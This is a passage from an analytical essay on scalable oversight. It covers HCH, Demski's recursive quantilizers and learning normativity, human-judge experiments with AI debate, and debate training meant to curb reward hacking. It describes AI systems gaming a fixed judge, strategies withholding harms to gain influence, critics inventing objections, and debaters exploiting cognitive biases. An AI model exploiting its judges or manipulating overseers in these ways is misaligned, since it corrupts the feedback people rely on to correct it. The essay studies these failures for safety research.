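This keeps the black-box access that makes HCH attractive, and Anna's strategy can now change. An early HCH might write, "The highest flood on record isn't the highest possible flood," and a later one might turn this into a method. But nothing outside the sequence checks the notes. If each revision has a 2% chance of adding a mistake that no later HCH removes, the chance of at least one such mistake after fifty revisions is 64%. The sequence may also settle on notes that lead HCH to recommend the same notes again. That would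 be another fixed point, and we would have no more reason to trust it than the earlier ones.

Paul Christiano has proposed something similar with an outside check, under the name of learning the human prior. Suppose that in a set of training photographs, huskies mostly stand on snow. A neural network may then learn that a picture with a white lower half shows a husky. People would find it far more plausible that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. The proposal is to search for notes $Z$ that people find plausible and that also help people predict known answers $y_i$ to questions $x_i$. The notes should score highly on

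$$\log \text{Prior}(Z) + \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, Z),$$

where both probabilities come from people. If the notes fill a library, AI systems can debate what follows from them and quote only short passages to the judge.

Suppose Anna starts out finding the rule that rivers rarely exceed their records twice as plausible as the argument for a higher flood. The argument gave a higher flood a 90% chance, and the rule gave it 20%. After the three rivers where a higher flood did occur, the evidence favours the argument by a factor of $0.9^3/0.2^3$, or about 91. Given Anna's starting odds, the argument is now about 46 times as plausible as the rule. In *Recursive Quantilizers II*, Demski says he doesn't really understand how Christiano sees this fitting together with HCH. One of his readers thought the calculation could run inside HCH, but only very inefficiently.

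Weighting strategies by their results leaves out Anna's opinion entirely, unless she supplies the candidates or chooses the test questions. This approach would reach 5.2 metres if the right strategy was among the candidates and did best on the checked rivers. The result would predict floods well, but it is hard to see in what sense it would still be an amplified Anna.

Demski suggests assuming that the person eventually notices and repairs every *Dutch book* against the HCH that a program can find efficiently. A Dutch book is a set of bets that is certain to lose money, although each bet looks fair to the person who accepts it. If 4.1 metres is the 500-year flood, the river has a 0.2% chance of reaching that height in any given year. But when someone asks Anna for that chance directly, she remembers that it happened once in thirty years and says 3.3%. A bettor could pay Anna 0.2 cents for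 a share that pays $1 if the river reaches 4.1 metres next year, sell it back to her for 3.3 cents, and make about 3 cents whatever the river does.

Once Anna sees the contradiction, she may decide that the 500-year flood must be higher than 4.1 metres. But she could equally decide that the 4.1-metre flood was a freak event. That isn't absurd, because a 500-year flood has about a 6% chance of appearing in thirty years of records. Either repair would stop the bettor, but only one would move her towards the right answer.

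Demski hoped an assumption of this kind might allow someone to prove a trust theorem for HCH, like the one for logical inductors. But the assumption contains the word "eventually", so Anna could satisfy it and still be wrong about the flood barrier when the town has to decide.

### Deliberation and trial and error

A commenter on Demski's post raised the main objection to the analogy, which was that HCH gets better at prediction through deliberation, while logical inductors do so through trial and error. Trial and error works eventually, but it optimises for the test rather than for what Anna wants. The commenter also expected "consequentialists", strategies that plan to achieve their own aims, to take over. They could do harm a limited number of times before the long-run guarantees took effect.

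For example, a strategy might be aimed at getting the flood barrier built, whatever the consequences. It gains influence by predicting floods as well as it can on every river that historians check. Then someone asks about the barrier, and the strategy's answer leaves out the damage to the town downstream. If the town later discovers the omission, the strategy loses its influence, but the barrier has already been built.

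In deliberation, the aims come from the person thinking. Ideas compete inside a person's head too, and some spread because they are comforting or catchy. A person who thinks well enough may be able to control such ideas, but the commenter admitted that nobody knows whether deliberation works.

A tree of Annas could have the same problem on a larger scale. A commenter on another discussion of HCH argued that a pattern lasts in a tree only if it repairs itself, meaning that someone who receives a slightly altered version steers back towards the original. A screen of flashing lights that brainwashes the viewer into passing it on wouldn't last, because a small change would break it. The commenter expected the lasting patterns to look like ordinary human nature, greatly exaggerated. Anna would find those much harder to notice than a screen of flashing lights.

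Demski replied that the two ways of improving are hard to separate. Comparing two explanations by Bayes' theorem is learning by trial and error, but it is also a normal part of thinking a problem through. The logical induction algorithm is trial and error, since it runs many programs without information about which ones are needed, and he called it "pretty unhelpful" as a design. He distinguished it from the logical induction criterion, which is a standard for deliberation. By that standard, people revise their beliefs rationally over time if nobody can exploit those beliefs too much. He also thought that in this setting one can prove a version of the claim that a strong enough deliberator can keep the competition among its own ideas under control.

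This answers the objection to the algorithm, because Anna could meet the criterion without holding a contest between all possible programs. But the commenter's worry about aims remains, because Anna could revise her beliefs just as rationally if she wanted the next town to flood.

### When the feedback itself may be wrong

Each of the four definitions relies on a final judge of what counts as better. In his research programme *learning normativity*, Demski asked how a system could learn if no such judge is fully reliable. His main example is language. Children learn correct English from people who make mistakes, and nobody can write down all the rules. But people are better at recognising correct English than at producing it, so they can correct themselves and sometimes become better speakers than their teachers.

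Anna could correct a system in a similar way, and she could do so on several levels:

- "4.1 metres is too low."
- "Don't judge a method by how closely it matches the highest flood on record."
- "Give less weight to my approval of a method if I have only seen it work on ordinary floods."

Any of these might be mistaken. A common way to deal with mistakes about what people want is to have the system learn what they want, rather than write it down in advance. But *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* points out that someone must then specify how the system should learn, and an imperfect specification can again cause big problems. If the system also learns how to learn, someone must specify how it does that, and the same problem returns one level up. Demski's approach is to have the system learn on every level at once. People can comment on only a few levels, so what the system learns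 on one level has to carry over to the others.

He also wants people to be able to object to how a system reached its answer, even if the answer looks fine. Simply deleting a bad line of reasoning teaches the system very little. Suppose a system gives equal weight to four hypotheses, and three of them are variants of the idea that whatever Anna approves of is good for her. If she rejects one variant, a system following ordinary probability theory spreads its weight over the other three hypotheses. The two remaining variants rise from 25% to 33% each, although her objection applies to them as well. To avoid this, the system would have to learn what kind of hypothesis she was objecting to.

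### Systems that judge other systems

Demski's attempt to meet these requirements builds on *quantilizers*, which optimise only mildly. A quantilizer starts with a distribution of options in which disasters are rare, ranks the options by a score that may be flawed, and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$. If disasters make up at most a share $c$ of the original options, the chance of picking one is at most

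$$\frac{c}{q},$$

because in the worst case every disaster lands in the top group. With $c$ at one in a million and $q$ at 1%, the risk is at most one in 10,000.

In *Recursive Quantilizers II*, the options are whole question-answering systems:

1. People supply a distribution of fairly safe systems and a first rule for scoring them. A quantilizer uses these to produce a new distribution of systems.
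2. The next round draws two systems at random from the new distribution. One supplies a scoring rule and the other supplies a distribution of safe candidates, and a quantilizer uses them to select again.
3. The rounds continue until another one would change nothing.

No system grades itself in this process. Human feedback is taken literally in the first round, so if Anna objects to treating the highest flood on record as the 500-year flood, the process eliminates systems that do this or would accept it from others. In later rounds, her feedback may be interpreted more freely. Her objection might also be applied to droughts, or one of her corrections might be recognised as a slip.

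In a practical version, a faster model would learn to imitate the result of each round, much as in iterated amplification. But there, a person decides at every stage how to use the machine's help, which may make the system safer but limits it to problems the person can break down well. In Demski's scheme, people can point out faults in human reasoning, and the system tries to improve on it. If people think HCH reasons ideally, the process should produce something like HCH.

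Some readers asked whether all this could just be advice to the person in HCH. Demski didn't think so, because a safe HCH uses only steps that people can understand, so it can't use alien concepts that a model has drawn from enormous amounts of data. His scheme could use them if some chain of improvements to human reasoning led people to approve of them. He argued that if his scheme can't use such concepts, no robustly aligned method can. That argument holds only if the process finds every improvement people would accept, and his own list of its problems makes that doubtful.

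The risk grows with each round. If every round multiplies the bound by 100, as in the example, a risk of one in a million becomes one in 10,000, then one in 100, and after the third round there is no bound. If the risk instead started at one in 10,000 and halved each round, the total could never exceed two in 10,000. A follow-up comment suggests requiring something like this halving. But earlier systems would have to estimate the risk, and a single bad estimate could lead to disaster.

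Random choices also allow values to drift. A poor scoring rule may select a bad system, which then supplies another poor rule, and the process may not correct this. The same comment proposes sampling only systems close to the current one. Even then, a system might give almost the same answers as its predecessor but slightly prefer successors with the opposite values.

If people run many rounds after giving very little feedback, the systems may produce nonsense, or treat human feedback as so likely to be mistaken that it no longer affects them. Demski expected that people would often have to restart training with all their feedback included. He didn't know how to tell when it would be safe to continue instead.

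He eventually suspected that quantilizers were the wrong starting point. Each round redefines good reasoning using the previous round's principles, so he saw no guarantee that a bettor couldn't exploit the changes between rounds. Logical induction rules out unlimited gains from such bets. It can also combine many partial experts, whereas a quantilizer has to choose a single system.

### How many levels of feedback?

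A reviewer for the Alignment Newsletter doubted that people can give good feedback on high levels. When people think about abstract rules, they often miss things that would be obvious in a concrete case. The reviewer asked whether Demski would accept a limit of five levels if people turned out to have nothing useful to say about the sixth.

Demski answered that it would depend on the reason. If people lack only working memory, the system should work out what they would say with more of it, provided they agree that more memory would make them better reasoners. He wanted a scheme that can accept feedback on any level, even if people rarely give it. Bayes' theorem likewise lets us update on any evidence, although we will only see some of it.

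The reviewer preferred a less ambitious goal. People could use a method that works well beyond human ability, notice when it begins to fail, and repair it. For example, a system could use a safe default in any situation not on an approved list, and people could extend the list as they learned more. Demski distrusted arguments that end with "it's probably fine", partly because even a system only slightly better than the best humans could have enormous influence.

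The less ambitious plan seems easier to carry out, but it depends on people noticing failures. If Anna underestimates the 500-year flood by a metre, centuries may pass before anyone finds out. For questions like hers, people would have to find the fault in the reasoning before the answer has any visible consequences.

### What a definition would have to show

Anna should have reason to trust each successor, but two Annas could judge the change. February's Anna can judge the plan in advance, and April's Anna can look back on it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) chooses to look back. It defines *reflective endorsement* as

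$$J_{\text{refl}}(\tau) = D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\theta_T),$$

where $\tau$ is everything that happened and $\theta_T$ is the person's preferences at the time of judging, $T$. The function $D_{\text{refl}}$ measures how far someone with those preferences supports what happened. This makes sense for a hard statistics course that Anna regrets in the first week and is glad of by the end. But if a persuasive assistant has talked her out of caring about the next town, she will be glad of that too. *Constructive Alignment* mentions judging over a period of time instead of at one moment, which would help only if some of the judging took place before the assistant succeeded.

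Asking for approval in advance at every step isn't enough either. Suppose each Anna accepts a successor who gives 5% less weight to the people downstream, because the difference seems too small to matter. After fifty steps, those people get about 8% of the weight they had at the start. The first Anna would be horrified by the last, even though every Anna approved of the next one. So the definition would also have to compare distant stages.

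It can't forbid every change, because Anna may learn that the water would only cover an empty field. She should then worry less about the barrier without caring any less about people. A record of her verdicts on barriers wouldn't show whether she had become less worried about the barrier or less concerned about people. The experimenters would have to ask her about other cases, such as one in which the water reaches a school.

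*Position* would require accuracy, competence, honesty and predictable rules, which help with almost any goal, whatever an idealised person would want. This differs from Yudkowsky's proposal most clearly on honesty. If idealised humanity approved of some well-meant deception, a system that followed its wishes would deceive people, and a system with fixed requirements would not. People can already check accuracy and competence against the world. An Anna who met all four requirements could still give too little weight to the people downstream, so the requirements would rule out some successors without settling which of the others is an improvement.

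The definition would also need a source of feedback for questions whose answers nobody knows. Old river records and outside experts can supply some, but researchers could test Demski's condition about contradictions without knowing the right answers. They could insert contradictory replies into what Anna reads and watch whether she notices and which reply she gives up. No experiment could confirm that she would eventually repair every contradiction that a program can find, but this would be hard to keep assuming if she still missed the same kind after years of practice.

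## How human judges err, and whether they improve

Researchers have measured how often real people, unlike the imaginary Anna, make mistakes when AI systems help them judge things they know little about. Some of their results are also relevant to whether people get better at such judgments.

### Debates about unfamiliar science

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The questions covered ten scientific topics, such as quantum computers and images of black holes. One question asked participants to choose between two statements about supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The correct answer was that the United States banned the flights and so held back an existing market. The alternative was that it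 paid for research into them and lost interest because they weren't viable.

Participants picked a statement, gave their confidence, read a debate between two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. Each copy defended one of the statements in three turns of at most 100 words. Another group instead questioned a single copy that argued for an assigned statement, which was false half the time. Researchers call this arrangement *consultancy* and use it as a comparison for debate.

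Among the 92 people in the main debate group, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. If debate had no effect, a change this large would occur less than 3% of the time (p = .028, after a correction for the number of tests). Among the 80 people in the consultancy group, who heard from a single persuasive adviser, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before, 48.8% after), but average confidence rose from 57% to 73%.

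The debate group started below the 50% expected from tossing a coin, so its accuracy would also have risen, to about 50%, if all 92 people had ignored the debate and tossed a coin afterwards. Coin-tossers would even get 53 or more right answers, as the participants did, about 9% of the time. But coin-tossers would tend to switch equally often whichever statement they began with, whereas 19 of the 54 participants who began with the wrong statement switched to the right one, and only 4 of the 38 who began with the right one switched away.

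Two other groups also read a debate before discussing it. With them included, 157 of 324 people (48.5%) were right before the debate and 190 (58.6%) were right after it. This ten-point gain is smaller than the sixteen-point gain in the main group, but it starts from an accuracy close to 50% and is very unlikely to be luck.

It is less clear whether the benefit carries over to related questions. A further 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. They had got 50.6% of the first questions right, and they got 58.4% of the second ones. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit transfers, because 58.4% is almost the same as the 57.6% in the main group. But their test of whether 58.4% was better than guessing gave a corrected p-value of 1.0, so guessing could easily explain the result. The true difference between the two debate groups could plausibly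 be more than ten points in either direction. If debate only helps with the exact claim under discussion, Anna would need a new debate for every question about her barrier.

### Three judges and a vote

Carro and colleagues also worked out what would have happened if judges had voted. After all the judgments were in, they grouped people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. The majority was right in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, and the latter was the highest final accuracy of any method they tried with people.

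Voting makes the debate's effect look bigger than it was for each person, because taking the majority's answer amplifies whichever way the members lean. The 216 people in the groups gained 13 points individually, while the groups gained 19.

When most of a group shared a false belief, the majority vote was usually wrong, even after the debate. Before the experiment, each participant had said which of two general claims about the topic they believed, for instance whether anyone had ever built a working supersonic aircraft. After the debate, the majority was right 83% of the time in groups where most people held the true general belief, but only 42% of the time in groups where most held the false one. The debate had still helped the latter groups a great deal, since they started at 19%.

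Discussion didn't improve accuracy. In one condition, two to four people talked for three to ten minutes after reading the debate, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. In another, each person talked with two AI models that argued for opposite statements, and accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance. Both groups still ended much more confident than they started.

Judges' confidence was still of some use. Of those who were at least 85% confident after a debate, 75% were right, but only a little more than a quarter of the judges in that analysis were that confident. Someone who needs reliable verdicts could keep only the confident ones and treat the other questions as unanswered.

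### When one side uses style to win

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read and judge one debate about a detective story. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side wrote in a style meant to exploit a known weakness in human judgment, such as trusting text because it is longer or sounds more technical. This was sometimes the side accusing the real culprit and sometimes the other, so the researchers could separate the effect of the style from the effect of being right.

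On average, the style moved judgments 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, and the true figure is probably between 3 and 14 points. If judges would otherwise have split evenly, about 59% would choose that side. Liu and colleagues tested four styles, with estimated effects between 7 and 11 points. None of the four effects was statistically reliable, so the experiment doesn't show which styles matter.

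The paper's title goes further than these results. Liu and colleagues rewrote only the speeches of the side that used the style, so the opponent's rebuttal answered an earlier version of the argument and never pointed out the flaws in the version the judge read. Debate is supposed to work because the opponent can point out such flaws. The researchers also tried each debate on six AI models first, and kept it only if the style had persuaded at least one model and dissuaded none. Both choices probably made the effect larger than it would be in a live debate. On the other hand, a live opponent could start using the same tricks.

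The experiment also had no group that read only the facts of the case, so we can't tell whether judges did better or worse with a slanted debate than they would have with no debate.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side with the truth spoke first, and 41% of the time when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this as an effect of speaking order, but two of the stories may have been easier than the others. There were only four stories, and the truth came first in every version of two of them and second in every version of the other two.

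After giving their verdict, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the debate. The 88 who correctly named the side with the slanted style had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the style may have protected them, but some may have rejected that side for other reasons and then been quicker to call it biased.

### When the judge already knows the AI's answer

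In practice, Anna may well know the AI system's answer before she starts to check it. Recchia and colleagues studied this situation with 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and translation from the invented language Lojban. For each question, they saw an answer from the AI model GPT-4 and were told that its answers were usually but not always right. They then spent about twenty minutes researching the question online. Half of them also got a list of things to look into, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

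The list made no difference. People were right 73% of the time with it and 74% without it. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so on average the participants would have done about as well if they had accepted all its answers without doing any research. The list failed partly because much of its advice was poor. For each question that GPT-4 had got wrong, Recchia and colleagues asked an expert which suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer, and the experts approved of only 39% of them.

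The participants also became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. One of them wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided." Many looked for something that contradicted the answer, found nothing, and took this as support for it.

That isn't always a mistake. Suppose Anna starts out 75% sure that the AI's answer is right. If it is wrong, her research has a 30% chance of turning up an objection, and if it is right, there is a 5% chance that she finds a spurious one. When she finds nothing, she should become about 80% sure. When she finds an objection, she should drop to about 33%. If we look only at the wrong answers, she finds nothing 70% of the time, so her average confidence in them should be

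$$0.7 \times 80\% + 0.3 \times 33\% \approx 66\%.$$

Her confidence in wrong answers should therefore fall on average, from 75% to 66%, even though she misses most of the errors. It would fall with other numbers too, as long as she weighs what she finds correctly. Recchia and colleagues saw confidence rise, which suggests that people gave too much weight to finding no errors, or to details that happened to fit. They call this *confirmation bias*, a tendency to favour evidence that supports one's existing beliefs.

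They also looked again at a well-known experiment from 2022, in which Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people talking with a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. On factual questions, people who ended up with the right answer had exchanged fewer messages with the model than people who ended up with the wrong one. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people answered the questions they knew and otherwise went along with the model. If Anna knows 40% of the answers, and the model is right about 75% of the others, this gives her a score of

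$$0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.75 = 85\%.$$

She outperforms the model even though she never catches a mistake by examining its reasoning. If the model began to mislead her on the questions she can't answer, she would go along with that too.

### Showing the evidence and hiding the verdict

If people lean too heavily on the AI's answer, one remedy is not to show it to them. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tried this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, where people and an AI fact-checker judged whether sentences written by the company's Gemini models were factually accurate. The fact-checker, which could search the web, was right about 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, and individual human raters were right about 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker reported the lowest confidence, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of the human raters was right 71.3%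 of the time. Using the majority vote for those sentences and the AI's answers for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

They then tested what help to give people on the hard sentences. They showed different groups different parts of the fact-checker's output:

| What the raters saw | Accuracy when the fact-checker's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the fact-checker | 71.3% | 61.5% |
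| Its search results and chosen quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with its reasoning and verdict | 86% | clearly worse than with no help |
| Two full write-ups that argued for opposite verdicts | no clear change | no clear change |

When raters saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict, they followed it both when it was right and when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy didn't improve. Showing them a verdict and a confidence score had much the same effect. Only search results and quotations reliably improved overall accuracy on the hard sentences, from 69.3% to 73.3%. Jain and colleagues later collected more ratings with this kind of help and took majority votes, which raised the accuracy of people and AI together to 91.3%.

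The two opposing write-ups resembled a debate in which each side speaks once. They stopped raters from following a wrong verdict but didn't help them find the right one. Neither write-up replied to the other, and together they were twice as long as anything else the raters saw. Jain and colleagues think many raters may have stopped reading.

### Why the results differ

These experiments contradict one another less than their titles suggest, because they compare different things. Carro and colleagues compared people before and after a fair debate, while Liu and colleagues compared debates with and without a slanted style. Debate can help people on average and still leave them open to manipulation. A gain of ten points from a fair debate and a loss of nearly nine to a manipulative opponent would almost cancel out, but this comparison is rough because the questions and debates were very different.

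Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information. In the debate about supersonic flights, one debater mentions that the passenger jet Concorde went into service in 1976, which nearly settles the question for a reader who didn't know it. In the debates about detective stories, by contrast, both sides worked from the same fixed set of facts and argued over what those facts meant.

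An earlier experiment fits this explanation. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they hadn't read. The debaters, most of them students from a university debate team, had read the story and could show the judge short quotations from it. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate and consultancy did about equally well, partly because GPT-4 was poor at finding useful quotations.

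A debate could therefore help Anna with the overlooked town downstream, but none of these experiments shows that it would help her much with the statistics of rare floods.

Anna's expectations also matter. The freelancers knew that GPT-4 was usually right, so its answer was a sensible default and they needed a good reason to reject it. In a debate between two copies of the same model, neither side's answer is the default. But if Anna can see that one side is giving the official answer of a system she trusts, she may treat the other side's objections as the freelancers treated their own research.

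### Mistakes that judges could unlearn

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell called for experiments with human judges, partly to find out whether people can be taught to judge better. Research on forecasting gave them some hope. In large forecasting tournaments, volunteers who took a short course on reasoning about probabilities predicted political events more accurately than those who hadn't.

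Forecasters have one big advantage over Anna, which is that they eventually find out what happened. Michael and colleagues gave their judges the same advantage. After every debate, the judge saw the correct answer and a score:

$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t.$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the judge gave to the correct answer, and $t$ is the number of times the judge chose to continue the debate. Before the deduction for length, a judge who gives the correct answer 50% scores −1, one who gives it 90% scores about −0.15, and one who gives it 1% scores −6.6. The score therefore penalizes misplaced certainty very heavily. A leaderboard ranked the judges by average score.

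The researchers went through the debates in which the judge was wrong and recorded why. More than one reason could apply to each:

- In 38% of them, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater.
- In 29%, the dishonest debater played on a false intuition that the judge already had.
- In 25%, the judge stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other.
- In 8%, the judge changed their mind and stopped at once, so nobody could respond to the new reasoning.
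- In 46%, the honest debater failed to use important evidence, which no amount of judge training would fix.

Stopping early looks like the easiest of these errors to correct. The deduction for length hardly justifies it, since a judge who is 80% sure gains from another round if it would leave them about 83% sure of one answer or the other. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring a second round, and another whenever the judge changes sides, which would work without Anna having to learn anything.

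It may be harder to stop judges from missing a clear argument. Liu and colleagues propose that judges go through a checklist on the evidence, the logic, and the replies to counterarguments before deciding. In their experiment, people who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. But nobody told these people what to look at. Physical evidence may just have been a good guide in these four stories, or better judges may have been more likely to notice it.

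### What practice might teach

The judges in the debates about stories varied a lot in accuracy, and each judge in the better half was right at least 90% of the time. Regular feedback may have helped them, but every judge received it, so there is no group without feedback to compare them with. The experiments with Carro and colleagues' science questions and with the detective stories can't show learning either, because each person judged only one debate for the experiment.

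The most suggestive numbers come from Jain and colleagues, who went back to the same pool of raters once it had more experience of fact-checking. Raters with no AI help were now right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1%. The quotations that had helped before no longer made a measurable difference, and showing the fact-checker's full output, including its reasoning, verdict and confidence, now made people less accurate. As people improve, they have less to gain from a helper's good advice, but its bad advice can still mislead them. Jain and colleagues conclude that the right kind of help will keep changing, and they suggest building AI assistants that also teach raters.

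The experiment doesn't prove that practice caused the increase of more than seven points, though that is the obvious explanation. The researchers didn't choose at random who got more practice, and the later round may not have had the same participants. If weaker raters had lost interest and left, average accuracy would have gone up even if no one had learned anything.

Judges who do learn may learn the wrong thing. Suppose the freelancers had found out the correct answer after each of their 48 questions. They would have noticed that when they disagreed with GPT-4, it was right more often than they were, and the quickest way to a better score would have been to stop disagreeing. Doing so would have raised their accuracy from 74% to 75% but made them useless as a check on the AI.

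Feedback can also teach people to spot only one kind of liar. In a study by Michael and colleagues with GPT-4 as the consultant, judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Its lies were so clumsy that they gave it away. Skilled people who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. A judge who had practised only on GPT-4 might have learned to trust any adviser who didn't make an obvious slip, which would leave them vulnerable to a better liar.

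A fair test of training would randomly assign half the judges to see the correct answer after each practice debate, and the other half to judge the same debates without seeing it. Both groups would then judge debates on new topics, with new debaters and no feedback. If untrained judges are right 58% of the time and training raises this to 68%, the researchers would need about 360 independent judgments from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Some of the new debates should include styles of manipulation that the judges never saw in practice.

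Anna could practise on the same rivers whose 300 years of records could be used to train a model, and learn which kinds of argument about rare floods tend to hold up. This practice would help her less against a debater who had found a new way to mislead her, and she would have to repeat it whenever the debaters got better.

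## What training against a fixed judge does

When systems are trained on the verdicts of a judge who doesn't keep practising, her verdicts become less reliable even though she hasn't changed, because training changes the answers she sees.

Suppose Anna accepts or rejects a system's answers about flood barriers. At the start, 70% of the answers are right, 29% are wrong in ordinary ways, and 1% are wrong but use a trick that always convinces her. She accepts 90% of the right answers and 20% of the ordinary wrong ones. In a very simple model of training, each round multiplies the share of each kind of answer by the rate at which Anna accepts it, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%:

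| Rounds of training | Right | Wrong in ordinary ways | Wrong, with the trick | Anna accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 29% | 1% | 70% |
| 4 | 98% | 0.1% | 2% | 90% |
| 40 | 51% | 0% | 49% | 95% |
| 80 | 1.5% | 0% | 98.5% | 99.8% |

The training looks successful after four rounds. Then accuracy collapses while Anna's approval keeps rising, so anyone who watched only her approval would think the system was still improving. Anna would have given the same verdict on each of these answers before training, but a weakness that used to affect one answer in a hundred now affects nearly all of them. An error rate that experts measured beforehand, like the $\varepsilon$ in Irving's protocol, would no longer apply. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, where a system earns more reward by exploiting mistakes in how someone awards it.

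The trick spreads because Anna accepts it more often than she accepts right answers. The trick would die out if a critic's objections cut her acceptance of it from 100% to 80% and changed nothing else, even though she would still usually fall for it.

### One speaker, a critic and a rebuttal

Early experiments trained debaters to argue for answers assigned by the researchers. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first clear gain in judges' accuracy from such training. But because the researchers chose the answers, these experiments can't show whether debate teaches a system to give better ones.

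In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) let the system choose its own answers. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI model assigns the rewards.) They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that level but soon overtook the judge.

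They compared four arrangements:

- With one speaker, Alice writes a solution and the judge decides whether her final answer is right.
- With a critic, Bob reads Alice's solution and criticises it in at most 50, 100 or 150 words before the judge decides. Bob is the same model with different instructions.
- With a critic and a rebuttal, Alice also gets to reply to Bob.
- With an answer key, a program checks Alice's answer and there is no judge. This gives a rough idea of the best result the other arrangements could achieve.

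The judge gives eight separate verdicts on each solution. Alice's reward $r$ is the share of those verdicts in her favour, and Bob's is $1-r$. In the setups with a judge, the researchers used the correct answers only for measurement.

To measure the judge's reliability they used the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC), which compares its verdicts with the truth:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}.$$

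Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of right answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and $c$ and $d$ are the numbers of wrong answers that it accepts and rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

Suppose 70 out of 100 answers are right. A judge who accepts 63 of these and 9 of the wrong ones has an MCC of 0.61. If the judge later accepts 69 right answers and 27 wrong ones, Alice's average reward rises from 72% to 96%, but the MCC falls to 0.20. The judge's verdicts are still correct 72% of the time, so counting correct verdicts would greatly overstate how well the judge does. A judge who accepted nine answers in ten regardless of their content would be correct 66% of the time, with an MCC of 0.

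With one speaker, the reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell. Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined. She learned several tricks unrelated to mathematics, and the most common one appeared in about 90% of her solutions 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and roughly stayed there. The answer key gave 77.3%, so the critic closed this fraction of the gap:

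$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 45\%.$$

The two-point gain is small. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that the critic raised the peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The estimate also rests on only three training runs with one speaker and four with a critic. The lack of a collapse matters more than the gain, because on questions without an answer key, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

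In an experiment with only a fifth of the problems, learning from the answer key carried over to new problems much less well than before, while learning to convince the judge was affected less. Kenton and colleagues suggest that tricks spread so easily because the judge has the same weaknesses on every question, whereas different problems need different mathematics. These weaknesses are systematic, so the eight verdicts per solution couldn't remove them.

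### Making the judge weaker

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. Its MCC fell most with one speaker, less with a critic, and least with a critic and a rebuttal. Alice's accuracy was lowest with one speaker, higher with a critic, and highest with a critic and a rebuttal. With the rebuttal, her accuracy under the weakened judge was nearly the same as under the normal judge with a critic alone. The weakened judge started out less reliable but got worse at about the same rate, and Kenton and colleagues think this rate may matter more than the starting level. In preliminary runs, the normal judge gained nothing from the rebuttal.

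In debates before the weakened judge, Bob mostly bluffed and invented mistakes, and Alice's rebuttals became accusatory. Bob's usual instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but his reward was higher whenever the judge rejected one. He often conceded early in training but rarely later. This can happen without payoff rules like Demski's, which were meant to make conceding worthwhile.

Reward also overrode bad instructions. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, she did so at first, but training raised her accuracy to about the usual peak. They call this a relatively mild test. A hidden aim that a system had acquired during training might be harder to remove.

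### When the critic exploits the judge

A critic can also exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards length, as Anna was. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will exploit the judge by default unless the rules restrict the players. Their 150-word limit prevented this, but it also restricts a critic with a real objection. Bob might need more than 150 words to explain to Anna why thirty years of records reveal little about a flood that comes once in 500 years.

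In similar experiments, Wells and colleagues (2026) saw the answers improve even though the critic learned to win with baseless objections, as Kenton and colleagues report. This could happen if, for example, such objections reduced the judge's acceptance of right answers from 90% to 40%, and of wrong answers from 20% to 10%. The judge would then reject most of the right answers, but a right answer would still be four times as likely as a wrong one to earn a reward, so training would still favour right answers. However, the verdicts would be nearly useless for deciding which answers to act on.

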